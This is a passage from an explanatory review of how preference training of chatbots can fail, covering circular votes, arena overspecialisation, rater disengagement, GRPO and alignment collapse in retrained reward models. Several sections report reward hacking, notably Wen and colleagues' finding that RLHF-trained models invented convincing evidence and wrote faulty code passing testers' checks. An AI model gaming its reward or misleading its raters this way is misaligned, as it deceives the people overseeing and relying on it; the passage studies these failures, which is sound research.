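If every *v* is 1, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. The values of *v* were closer to 1 and varied less for the app users' choices than for Chatbot Arena votes, so a single score per model described the app users' choices better.

The comparison has two weaknesses. About 98 per cent of the app votes came from Joyland, an app for chatting with fictional characters, whose users may want similar things from a model. Variation in *v* also does not prove that circles exist. If every *v* is positive, model *i* beats model *j* exactly when *u*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ is larger than *u*ⱼ/*v*ⱼ, so this ratio ranks all the models in a single order.

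All these results compare whole models, averaged over many prompts, but a reward model scores individual answers. Averaging may hide circles among answers, because a circle on one prompt can cancel out a circle in the opposite direction on another. Finding such circles would require many people to compare at least three answers to the same prompt, and arena votes are spread over too many different prompts for that.

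### Circles in the judgments of AI models

More is known about circles when an AI model does the judging. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two models compare answers from four trios of chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's choices were circular on 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices were circular on 20.9 to 22.9 per cent, not far below the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses.

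One cause of the circles was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Xu and colleagues then ranked 20 chatbots with GPT-4-Turbo, showing it each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results. No circles remained between the chatbots overall, though there were circles on individual instructions. Human votes could likewise form no circles between chatbots overall even if there are circles among individual answers.

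The rates are not direct evidence about people. They measure how often a single judge contradicts itself, but combining votes can produce a cycle even when every judge is consistent, as in the Condorcet paradox.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but it tests AI judges for circularity, not the human preferences. Most of those preferences could not have been circular, because they come from scores on Reddit and Stack Exchange. The dataset counts one comment as preferred to another if it has a higher score despite appearing later. Each comment has one score, so these comparisons always fit a single ranking.

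### When a circle makes a model cycle

Circular preferences make a model cycle only if each round of training moves it towards whatever beats its current answers. If developers instead collect votes once, on an even mix of brief, warm and detailed answers, the three styles get equal scores and training doesn't push the model towards any of them.

A warm model would then become brief, then detailed, then warm again, like the program that learned rock-paper-scissors by self-play. Each version would beat the one before it by two to one.

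Real training is less extreme because the penalty for moving away from the starting model slows each change. The circles in arena votes are also slight, so they would push a model only weakly. An improvement that nearly all users value, such as fewer mistakes, could easily outweigh them.

A near tie can cause similar swings even when votes don't run in circles. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two answers with almost equal support. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, standard preference training always produces the slightly more popular answer. If that answer's support falls from 51 to 49 per cent, the model switches completely to the other. Small changes in taste, or in who votes, could therefore make a chatbot alternate between two styles.

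### Training towards a mixture

Google DeepMind researchers introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2024. They train a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then look for a policy, π, that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent, π′:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ preferred to } \pi')$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove that if one answer beats all the others, the solution is to give that answer every time, even if the others beat each other in a circle. If no answer beats all the others, and there are no ties, the solution mixes at least three answers. In the example, the solution is to give brief, warm and detailed answers a third of the time each.

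Voting theorists have known this solution, called a maximal lottery, since the 1960s. In a circle of three, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins in the early Chatbot Arena circle were 20, 2 and 2 votes. The 20-vote margin was between the two models other than GPT4All, so GPT4All's share is 20/24, or 83 per cent, and the other two get 8 per cent each.

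Under this rule, if RWKV's lead over ChatGLM doubled to 40 votes, RWKV's share would fall from 8 to 5 per cent. Kim and colleagues list this as a general weakness of maximal lotteries. It means that a chatbot could give an answer less often because people had come to like it more. Nash learning also shares standard training's problem with near ties, since with two answers it always picks the more popular one. Kim and colleagues propose a method that links each answer's share to the proportion of people who rank it first, so a small change in support would have a small effect.

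Even when the goal is a mixture of styles, training may not settle on it. Suppose a model starts out giving brief answers half the time, warm answers a quarter of the time and detailed answers a quarter of the time. In each round, training multiplies each style's probability by e^(6*a*), where *a* is the style's win rate against the current model minus one half, and then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1. The second version in the table adds a pull towards the starting model by applying the same multiplication to the geometric mean of each style's current and starting probabilities.

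| Round | Brief / warm / detailed, without a pull | Brief / warm / detailed, with a pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 25 / 25% | 50 / 25 / 25% |
| 4 | 21 / 18 / 61% | 37 / 24 / 39% |
| 9 | 14 / 76 / 10% | 41 / 23 / 36% |
| 14 | 87 / 7 / 7% | 40 / 24 / 36% |

Without the pull, a model that starts from any unequal mixture circles the equal mixture, and each swing is larger than the last. The product of the three probabilities is largest when they are equal. Multiplying each probability by its e^(6*a*) leaves the product unchanged, because the three values of *a* add up to zero, but it raises the sum of the probabilities above 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 shrinks the product, so every round takes the model further from equality. With small steps, the average of all the versions still comes close to the equal mixture, but using that average would mean keeping every old version or training a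 new model to imitate them all.

With the pull, the model settles, but not at the equal mixture. A rival that always gave detailed answers would win about 53 per cent of votes against the final model in the table. The DeepMind researchers used a similar idea, training the policy against a blend of itself and the starting model, and proved that it converges in a simplified setting. It is less clear whether a full-sized chatbot would settle as neatly, because its training relies on estimated preferences and approximate updates.

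### Tuning a model to arena voters

Votes on Chatbot Arena provide clearer evidence of overspecialisation than of cycling. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick second on the site's leaderboard. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which tended to give long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version Meta released to the public later entered the leaderboard in 32nd place. The two versions may have differed in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that tuning a model to voters' tastes can raise its rank considerably.

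LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that Meta should have made clear that the model was customised. It published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could judge the answers themselves, added the public version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules. It already offered rankings that adjust for length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer more useful.

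Later that month, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a broader criticism of the arena. They reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which results to publish. They also found that a few large companies received far more of the voting data than others. In their experiment, adding arena data to a model's training roughly doubled its win rate on a test built from arena prompts.

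Choosing the highest-rated of many variants inflates its rating even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 identical variants each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the published model would gradually correct this error, but they would not lower the rating of a model that had learned what arena voters like, because the new voters would like it too.

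LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness. It said that all developers could test models before release, that such testing helps them learn what people want, and that some of the paper's figures were wrong. It also objected that the training experiment measured success with an AI judge instead of human votes. That is a fair objection to treating the experiment as evidence about people, but it doesn't explain the fall from second place to 32nd.

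Adding many similar models to a pool can also distort the ratings of the other models. Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent of the time, and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo ratings predict that A will beat C only 63 per cent of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe the same weakness in reward models, where adding paraphrases of one answer to the training data can change the scores of unrelated answers. Maximal lotteries avoid this problem because copies of an option split its probability and leave the probabilities of other options unchanged.

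A model can beat every rival in the votes and still be overspecialised. Llama 4 Maverick won overall among the five text models that Gharat and colleagues compared, ahead of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even a perfectly consistent majority can reward charm over accuracy, and the votes alone can't show when it does.

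## Raters who can no longer tell good answers from bad

Disengagement between a chatbot and its raters would probably be gradual, unlike in the numbers game, where it is sudden. As the chatbot's answers improve, fewer raters can tell which of two is better, and the rest guess or go by something easier to judge, such as tone.

### How many votes a small difference takes

Suppose people prefer one answer to another by 60 to 40. A developer needs about 96 votes to distinguish this from an even split at the usual 95 per cent level, compared with about 9,600 for a near tie of 51 to 49, like the closest one in the Chatbot Arena circle of image models. When *d* is the distance between the winner's share and one half, the number of votes is:

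$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{d}\right)^2 \approx \frac{0.96}{d^2}$$

These figures are low, because with 96 votes a real 60 to 40 preference would pass the test only about half the time. To detect a preference four times out of five, a developer needs about 194 votes if the split is 60 to 40 and about 19,600 if it is 51 to 49.

Preferences can be this close even when one answer is much better. If 20 per cent of raters can tell which answer is better and the others toss a coin, the better answer gets 60 per cent of the votes. If only 2 per cent can tell, it gets 51 per cent. When the share of raters who can judge falls tenfold, it takes about a hundred times as many votes to detect the preference.

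A reward model pools votes from many pairs of answers, so no single pair needs thousands of votes. But training still weakens as raters' preferences approach an even split. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60 to 40 preference gives a score difference of 0.41, and a 51 to 49 preference gives 0.04. If β, which multiplies the score difference, is 5, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7.6 for the 60 to 40 preference and by only 1.2 for the 51 to 49 preference.

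### No difference, a false difference, or disagreement

Raters can fail to identify the better answer in three ways, which call for different remedies:

| What raters do | Votes | Effect on training | How a developer could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| See no difference | Evenly split, and raters often change their choice when asked again | Almost none | Show raters the same pair twice |
| See a false difference | Mostly for the worse answer | Makes worse answers more common | Check the answers without relying on the raters |
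| Disagree | Evenly split, but each rater is consistent | Almost none, although people care about the choice | Show raters the same pair twice and ask for reasons |

Raters have disengaged in the strict sense only if they see no difference between the answers. Collecting more votes helps if a few raters in the group can still tell which answer is better. But when most raters are wrong about which is better, more votes only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

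### Groups of equal scores

Disengagement has an exact mathematical form in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train models on mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program typically scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{average score of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's scores}}$$

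Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update's strength is proportional to the standard deviation. With eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0.50 when four are right, 0.33 when one or seven are right, and 0 when none or all are right. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts produces no update with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. One remedy is to keep sampling until the group contains both a right and a wrong answer. This takes an average of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 attempts, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization*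 (2025).

| Chance of solving the problem | Groups of eight with no update | Average attempts until one is right and one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 17% | 5 |
| 90% | 43% | 10 |
| 95% | 66% | 20 |
| 99% | 92% | 100 |

Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would produce no update.

*DAPO* (2025), a report by researchers at ByteDance and two universities, describes a training method that drops such groups and samples more problems until the batch is full. Adding this step, after several other improvements, raised a model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition from 42 to 50 per cent. The extra sampling can slow training. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to rate image quality, about 16 per cent of groups had equal scores. Resampling removed them all and slightly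 improved the ratings, but training took about 40 per cent longer, so the researchers went back to plain GRPO.

Dropping groups of answers that all get the same score makes sense when the check is accurate, because the model learns little from a problem it always solves. If the judge is a person who can't tell the answers apart, equal scores may hide large differences in quality. Training would then continue only on questions where raters can see a difference, and the model would improve mainly in ways that are easy to see.

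Exact ties are rare when a reward model provides the scores, but dividing by the standard deviation then exaggerates small differences. Two answers that score 7.00 and 7.01 get advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if they had scored 5 and 9, so a meaningless difference can affect training as much as a large one. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so small differences in score produce small advantages.

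### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In the clearest experiment on false differences, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the results before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

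For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on the judgments of people who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest available tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
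|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more often correct after training. In the first row, the readers did worse than chance, so they had not merely lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests the students wrote, whereas those written before training usually failed the first test.

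The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average instead of 540, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often, which shows that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The readers had been wrong more than 40 per cent of the time before the training, which suggests that three minutes was too short for the long passages. The experiment is good evidence about raters who are already near their limit, but weaker evidence about people with more time or easier questions. It also used models far less capable than today's. Newer models might give raters fewer wrong answers to catch, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

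### When experienced researchers disagree

Raters with more expertise don't necessarily agree with each other. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgments that a researcher was still strongly confident in after discussion, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues built their final test from 92 pairs where a confident researcher's scores for the two proposals also differed by at least two points out of five.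 Other researchers agreed with those choices 77 per cent of the time.

They also analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed:

| Main reason | Share of disagreements | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work | 23% | Running the experiment |
| Different weight on importance, novelty and feasibility | 21% | Possibly nothing |
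| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | More careful reading |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer writing |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the prompt | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | – |

Some of this disagreement came from mistakes that better conditions could prevent. A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. The schedule did allow only about six minutes of individual work and four of discussion. The AI model had also filtered out its weaker proposals beforehand, so the remaining ones may have been unusually hard to tell apart. Raters face a similar difficulty when a well-trained chatbot produces two good answers to the same question.

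Agreement is also an imperfect standard. Anthropic explains in its summary of the study that human judgment is the only ground truth available for tasks this hard to verify. Researchers who share a mistaken expectation can agree and still be wrong.

### Tasks that a program can check

The main reply to this worry is that much of today's training doesn't depend on raters. A program that runs code or checks a mathematical proof can still identify correct answers as models improve. If the problems become too easy, developers can find harder ones. The risk of disengagement should then lie mainly in open-ended work, such as choosing a research question or giving personal advice.

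Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers produced by leading AI agents. This fits the idea that models improve more slowly where feedback is weaker. It also shows that those reviewers hadn't disengaged, since they could still recognise poor work. They may find it harder to rank papers once most are good.

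Even checkable tasks need thorough checks. Wen and colleagues used programming problems that had 34 tests on average, but they based the reward on only two of each problem's tests, and the model learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests.

### Setters and solvers

When a model's training problems become too easy, setter-and-solver training can have another model, the setter, write harder ones for it to solve. The two often start as copies of the same model. To discourage impossible problems, researchers reward the setter for problems of medium difficulty, much as the reduced virulence method rewards parasites for losing some of their contests.

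Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a single model to both set and solve problems. The reward for setting a problem is zero if the solver always or never solves it, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times, so it favours problems that are hard but not impossible. A program checks the answers by running the code. The models trained this way, without any human-written problems, did better on average at mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of such problems.

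R-Zero, another 2025 system, has no such check. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the setter most when half of the solver's attempts give that answer. Li, Huang and colleagues ran it for ten rounds with a small model in *Questioning the Questions* (2026). The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth.

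Much of the trouble came from questions with missing or contradictory conditions. The solver answers such questions inconsistently, so they look moderately difficult. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. Keeping only questions with intermediate agreement among the solver's answers lowered the valid share further, to 27.6 per cent. By the tenth round, the solver's most common answer was correct for only about 2 per cent of the valid questions, so it was training almost entirely on wrong answers.

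To test whether the invalid questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The solver trained on the repaired set scored 49.9, and the other scored 46.5. The setter also increasingly wrote variations on the same few problems. The five most common types made up 17 per cent of the training questions in the first round and 69 per cent in the fifth. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) likewise finds that the setter's questions stagnate early, and that standard measures based on wording don't detect the stagnation.

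Li and colleagues' own version first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions, using labels from a stronger model, and penalises the setter for repetition. This version's best score was 51.9, in the tenth round. Removing the validity check led to a late collapse, while removing the repetition penalty caused only a mild decline. Every round also reused some of the original labelled examples, so the system had reference data from outside the loop.

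Rewarding problems of middling difficulty may matter less than checking the answers. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model inserts bugs into real software and learns to repair them, and the software's tests check the repairs. It outperformed the same model trained on human-written descriptions of bugs. But rewarding the model for inserting bugs according to how often it could repair them was hardly better than rewarding it for any valid bug. The researchers suggest that bugs of the wrong difficulty waste effort without doing harm. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), similarly argues that this kind of training works remarkably well when a program can check the answers and tends to collapse when nothing ties the rewards to reality.

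For open-ended tasks, *J-Zero* (2026) has a third model judge the answers, so the result depends on that judge's blind spots. If people judged instead, an even split would again be hard to interpret. A setter rewarded for questions that divide human raters could produce hard questions, but could just as well produce vague ones or matters of taste.

### AI help for raters

AI models could also help raters by pointing out errors, writing tests or arguing for each side. In the earlier example, raising the share of raters who can judge from 2 to 20 per cent would cut the number of votes needed from 9,600 to 96. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They tested an automated detector based on a model's internal activity. A similar detector had identified deliberately planted faults almost perfectly, but theirs did little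 better than chance on errors that arose through ordinary preference training.

*TASTE* tests how useful AI models could be as advisers on research proposals. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the confident researchers 60 per cent of the time, while other researchers did so 77 per cent of the time. The other models did no better than chance. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

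An adviser like this could make the votes look more informative than they are. If every rater followed the same model's advice and it was right 60 per cent of the time, the votes would be unanimous on every pair and wrong on 40 per cent of them. On those pairs, raters who had seen no difference between the answers would now see a false one, and their agreement would hide the problem from developers. Developers would need to test raters on answers with known errors, with and without the adviser, to find out whether it helps.

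## Reward models retrained on the outputs they judge

Preference training can go wrong even if raters judge every answer correctly and never change their minds, because the policy learns from a reward model that only approximates their preferences. When the reward model is retrained on the policy's outputs, the two models adapt to each other.

### Why developers retrain reward models

A reward model trained on the starting model's answers becomes less reliable as the policy improves, according to the 2024 survey *RLHF Deciphered*. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the original comparisons, the reward model gives long answers high scores, and the policy writes longer and longer ones, well past the length people prefer.

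Researchers call this over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a stage of training in which raising the reward model's score lowers true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for huge numbers of human judgments. They let a large reward model stand in for people, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. The large model's "gold" score counted as true quality. As reinforcement learning raised the smaller models' scores, the gold score rose and then fell:

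$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d* measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when *d* is 4.5 and returns to its starting value when *d* is 12.2.

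Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspected this result depended on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

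Gao and colleagues also predicted how much retraining would help. Splitting the same distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β*d* log *k* to the gold score. In the example, four rounds would raise the score at a distance of 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3. The formula also implies that the highest possible score grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. They did not test the prediction.

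### The policy leads and the reward model follows

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining the reward model can itself go wrong. They describe the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. For example, a supermarket that knows the corner shop will adjust its prices in response should choose the prices that work best after the shop has done so. In preference training, the policy leads by producing answers, and the reward model follows when it is trained on comparisons of those answers.

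Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers and φ for the reward model's. The policy's objective, *J*, is its average score minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If φ\*(θ) is the reward model that results from full retraining on the policy's answers, the effect of a small change in the policy has two parts:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

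The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second is the steering term, which measures how new answers change the reward model and how that changes the policy's score. Training usually leaves this term out, even when developers retrain the reward model regularly.

Gauthier and colleagues show that including it amounts to ordinary training with a different reward, which they call the effective reward:

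$$\tilde r_\theta(x,y) = r_{\phi^*(\theta)}(x,y) + \langle \bar g_r(\theta),\, I^\theta(x,y)\rangle$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x*, *y* | A prompt and an answer to it |
| r̃ with subscript θ | The effective reward for that answer |
| *r* with subscript φ\*(θ) | The score from the fully retrained reward model |
| ḡ with subscript *r* | The change in the reward model that would raise the policy's average score fastest |
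| *I* with superscript θ | The change in the reward model if this answer counted slightly more in its training |
| ⟨ , ⟩ | The inner product, which is positive if the two changes point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones |

An answer therefore earns a bonus if training on it would raise the reward model's scores for the policy's answers, and a penalty if it would lower them. This could encourage the policy to manipulate the reward model, but the raters' labels limit what it can gain. Suppose the reward model learns to predict true quality by minimising its squared errors, and can add any constant to all its scores. After full retraining, its errors on the policy's answers must average zero, since otherwise a different constant would fit better. The policy's average score then equals its average true quality, so the policy can raise its score only by improving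 its answers.

### Collapse round by round

Gauthier and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the reward model can only draw a straight line although true quality has a peak. A version with one dimension is enough to follow each step. Suppose quality depends only on an answer's length *y*, in hundreds of words, and is highest at 200 words:

$$U(y) = 10\,e^{-0.3(y-2)^2}$$

The reward model gives a score of *wy*, where *w* is the reward per hundred words. The policy chooses the length that maximises *wy* − 0.1*y*², where the second part is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best choice is *y* = 5*w*. The reward model then sees the true quality of that answer and changes *w* by 0.01 × (*U* − *wy*) × *y*. If *w* starts at 0.2, the rounds go as follows:

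| Round | Length in words | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 136 | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 194 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 283 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 376 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 397 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 396 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Retraining starts to make the answers worse after round 3. The round 3 answer is almost the ideal length, but the reward model scores it only 0.8 when the correct score is 10. Retraining can raise that score only by increasing the reward per word, so the policy then writes a longer, worse answer. The same happens after round 4. By round 7, the reward model scores the policy's answer correctly, but it still gives higher scores to longer answers when shorter ones would be better.

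Neither side now changes any further, so this state is stable but mediocre. Gauthier and colleagues call the failure alignment collapse, and prove that under certain conditions the policy in their simple case always overshoots and stays there. A policy trained on the effective reward would do much better. Fully retraining the reward model on answers of any given length would make their score equal their quality, so this policy would maximise *U*(*y*) − 0.1*y*² and stop at 194 words.

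The paper's simulation has 50 dimensions, only three of which affect quality. Over 300 rounds, the ordinary policy moved further and further along the 47 irrelevant dimensions while true quality fell. The paper also describes a less settled form of collapse that would look more like cycling, where the policy has already moved on to exploit another error by the time the reward model corrects the first.

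### The correction and its tests

Computing the exact steering term for a large model is impractical, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify it. Their method, foresighted policy optimisation, adds this correction to an answer's score, multiplied by a constant that sets its strength:

$$-\,(r - U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$$

Retraining lowers the scores of answers the reward model overrated and raises the scores of those it underrated. The size of the change depends on how far off the original score was and how strongly the answer's score responds to changes in the reward model.

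Developers don't know *U*, so a second version of the correction estimates the error from how the score changed when the reward model was last retrained. If an answer's score fell from 3 to 2.5, the reward model was probably overrating it, and the correction lowers its score further. Either version adds about one gradient calculation per answer.

The first test ran for 4,000 rounds and used a small neural network with two layers of 32 units as the reward model. Ordinary training approached the best point and then moved away, while training with the correction reached it. Either of two simpler changes also largely prevented collapse without the correction: widening the layers to 256 units, or training on every answer collected so far instead of the latest 50. Training on the latest 500 did not reliably help.

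The second test trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. In each of 500 rounds, it wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. Another AI model then compared the trained versions' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | First's share without ties |
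|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction using estimates, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using true preferences, against correction using estimates | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

General knowledge hardly changed, with all three versions scoring about 49 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

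The 63 per cent result is less impressive than it looks, because the correction used the simulated rater's preferences to choose among the eight answers, while ordinary training had only the reward model's scores. The rater was also a frozen copy of the starting model and preferred answers to which it assigned higher probability, so the corrected model may have won partly because it had changed less from that starting point. Some of its answers were evasive. When asked which Gulf state is called "the United what?", it replied that it had no information, while both other versions named the United Arab Emirates.

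The version that uses estimates is the one developers could apply, but the evidence for it is weak. Counting each tie as half a win lowers its share of wins to 52.5 per cent. The reported 2.9 per cent probability of so many wins by chance comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 5.7 per cent. The experiment used a single training run on a laptop, and only the last layer of the reward model was trained. Gauthier and colleagues didn't compare the trained models with the starting model, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training made Llama worse.

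### How general the collapse is

The derivation assumes strong convexity, meaning the reward model's training error is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Without it, full retraining could lead to different final models, and the formula for the steering term might not describe what happens. Gauthier and colleagues checked their small network at 81 points during training and found that the assumption failed at every one. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed with the full formula. This agreement supports the simplification but not the full formula, because both depend on the same theory.

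A more important limit is that collapse was worst when the reward model was too weak to represent true quality. In the example about length, a reward model that could fit a curve would have learned that 400 words is too many. Today's reward models are far larger, but human preferences are also far more complicated than a single peak, so it is hard to say whether these models can represent them.

Other experiments suggest that retraining usually helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with a larger reward model standing in for human raters. Policies that had moved far from the starting model performed worse than it after one round, but policies at the same distance performed better than it after four. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained.

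The best results came from keeping the comparisons from all rounds, which works like an archive. Wolf and colleagues also got better results by restarting the policy from the original model each round. When they continued from the previous policy instead, it over-optimised in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model kept being retrained on new data.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested much more frequent retraining. They updated both a nine-billion-parameter policy and its reward model after every 64 comparisons, and asked for comparisons where the reward model was least certain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy did as well as one trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. They project that the reduction would be a thousandfold at a million comparisons, but that is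 an extrapolation.

They also found that earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then got sharply worse. They prevented this decline by adding a small positive number to every training signal. If the reward model gives answer A a 70 per cent chance of beating answer B, the signals would normally be 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. Adding 0.01 makes them 0.21 and −0.19. The modified method still treats the reward model as fixed at each step, so either the decline had a different cause from alignment collapse, or foresight is not the only way to prevent that collapse.

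In both studies the raters were simulated and their preferences never changed. But Asghari and colleagues cite 2022 work by Anthropic, which found that periodic retraining on fresh human comparisons improved a chatbot. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), five rounds of retraining with fresh labels from an AI model stopped a bias from growing, but the answers improved less.

### Judges that change with the policy

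Other researchers update the reward model and the policy together without a steering term. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating them so that the reward model can keep telling the latest policy's answers apart. *Cooper* (2025) adds a check for questions with known answers. A fixed rule picks a correct answer from the policy's attempts, another model writes a wrong version of it, and the reward model learns to tell the two answers apart. The policy can't influence the rule, so the check provides reference data from outside the loop.

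For open-ended tasks, several recent systems use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes how a fixed rubric can cause disengagement. Early in training, the rubric may be so strict that every answer scores low, leaving the policy little to learn from. Later, the policy may find shortcuts that satisfy the criteria without improving its answers. *EvoRubrics* trains a rubric writer alongside the policy, adding finer criteria as the policy improves. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses changing rubrics to train a model that writes research reports, because a rubric written in advance can't account for evidence the model finds later.

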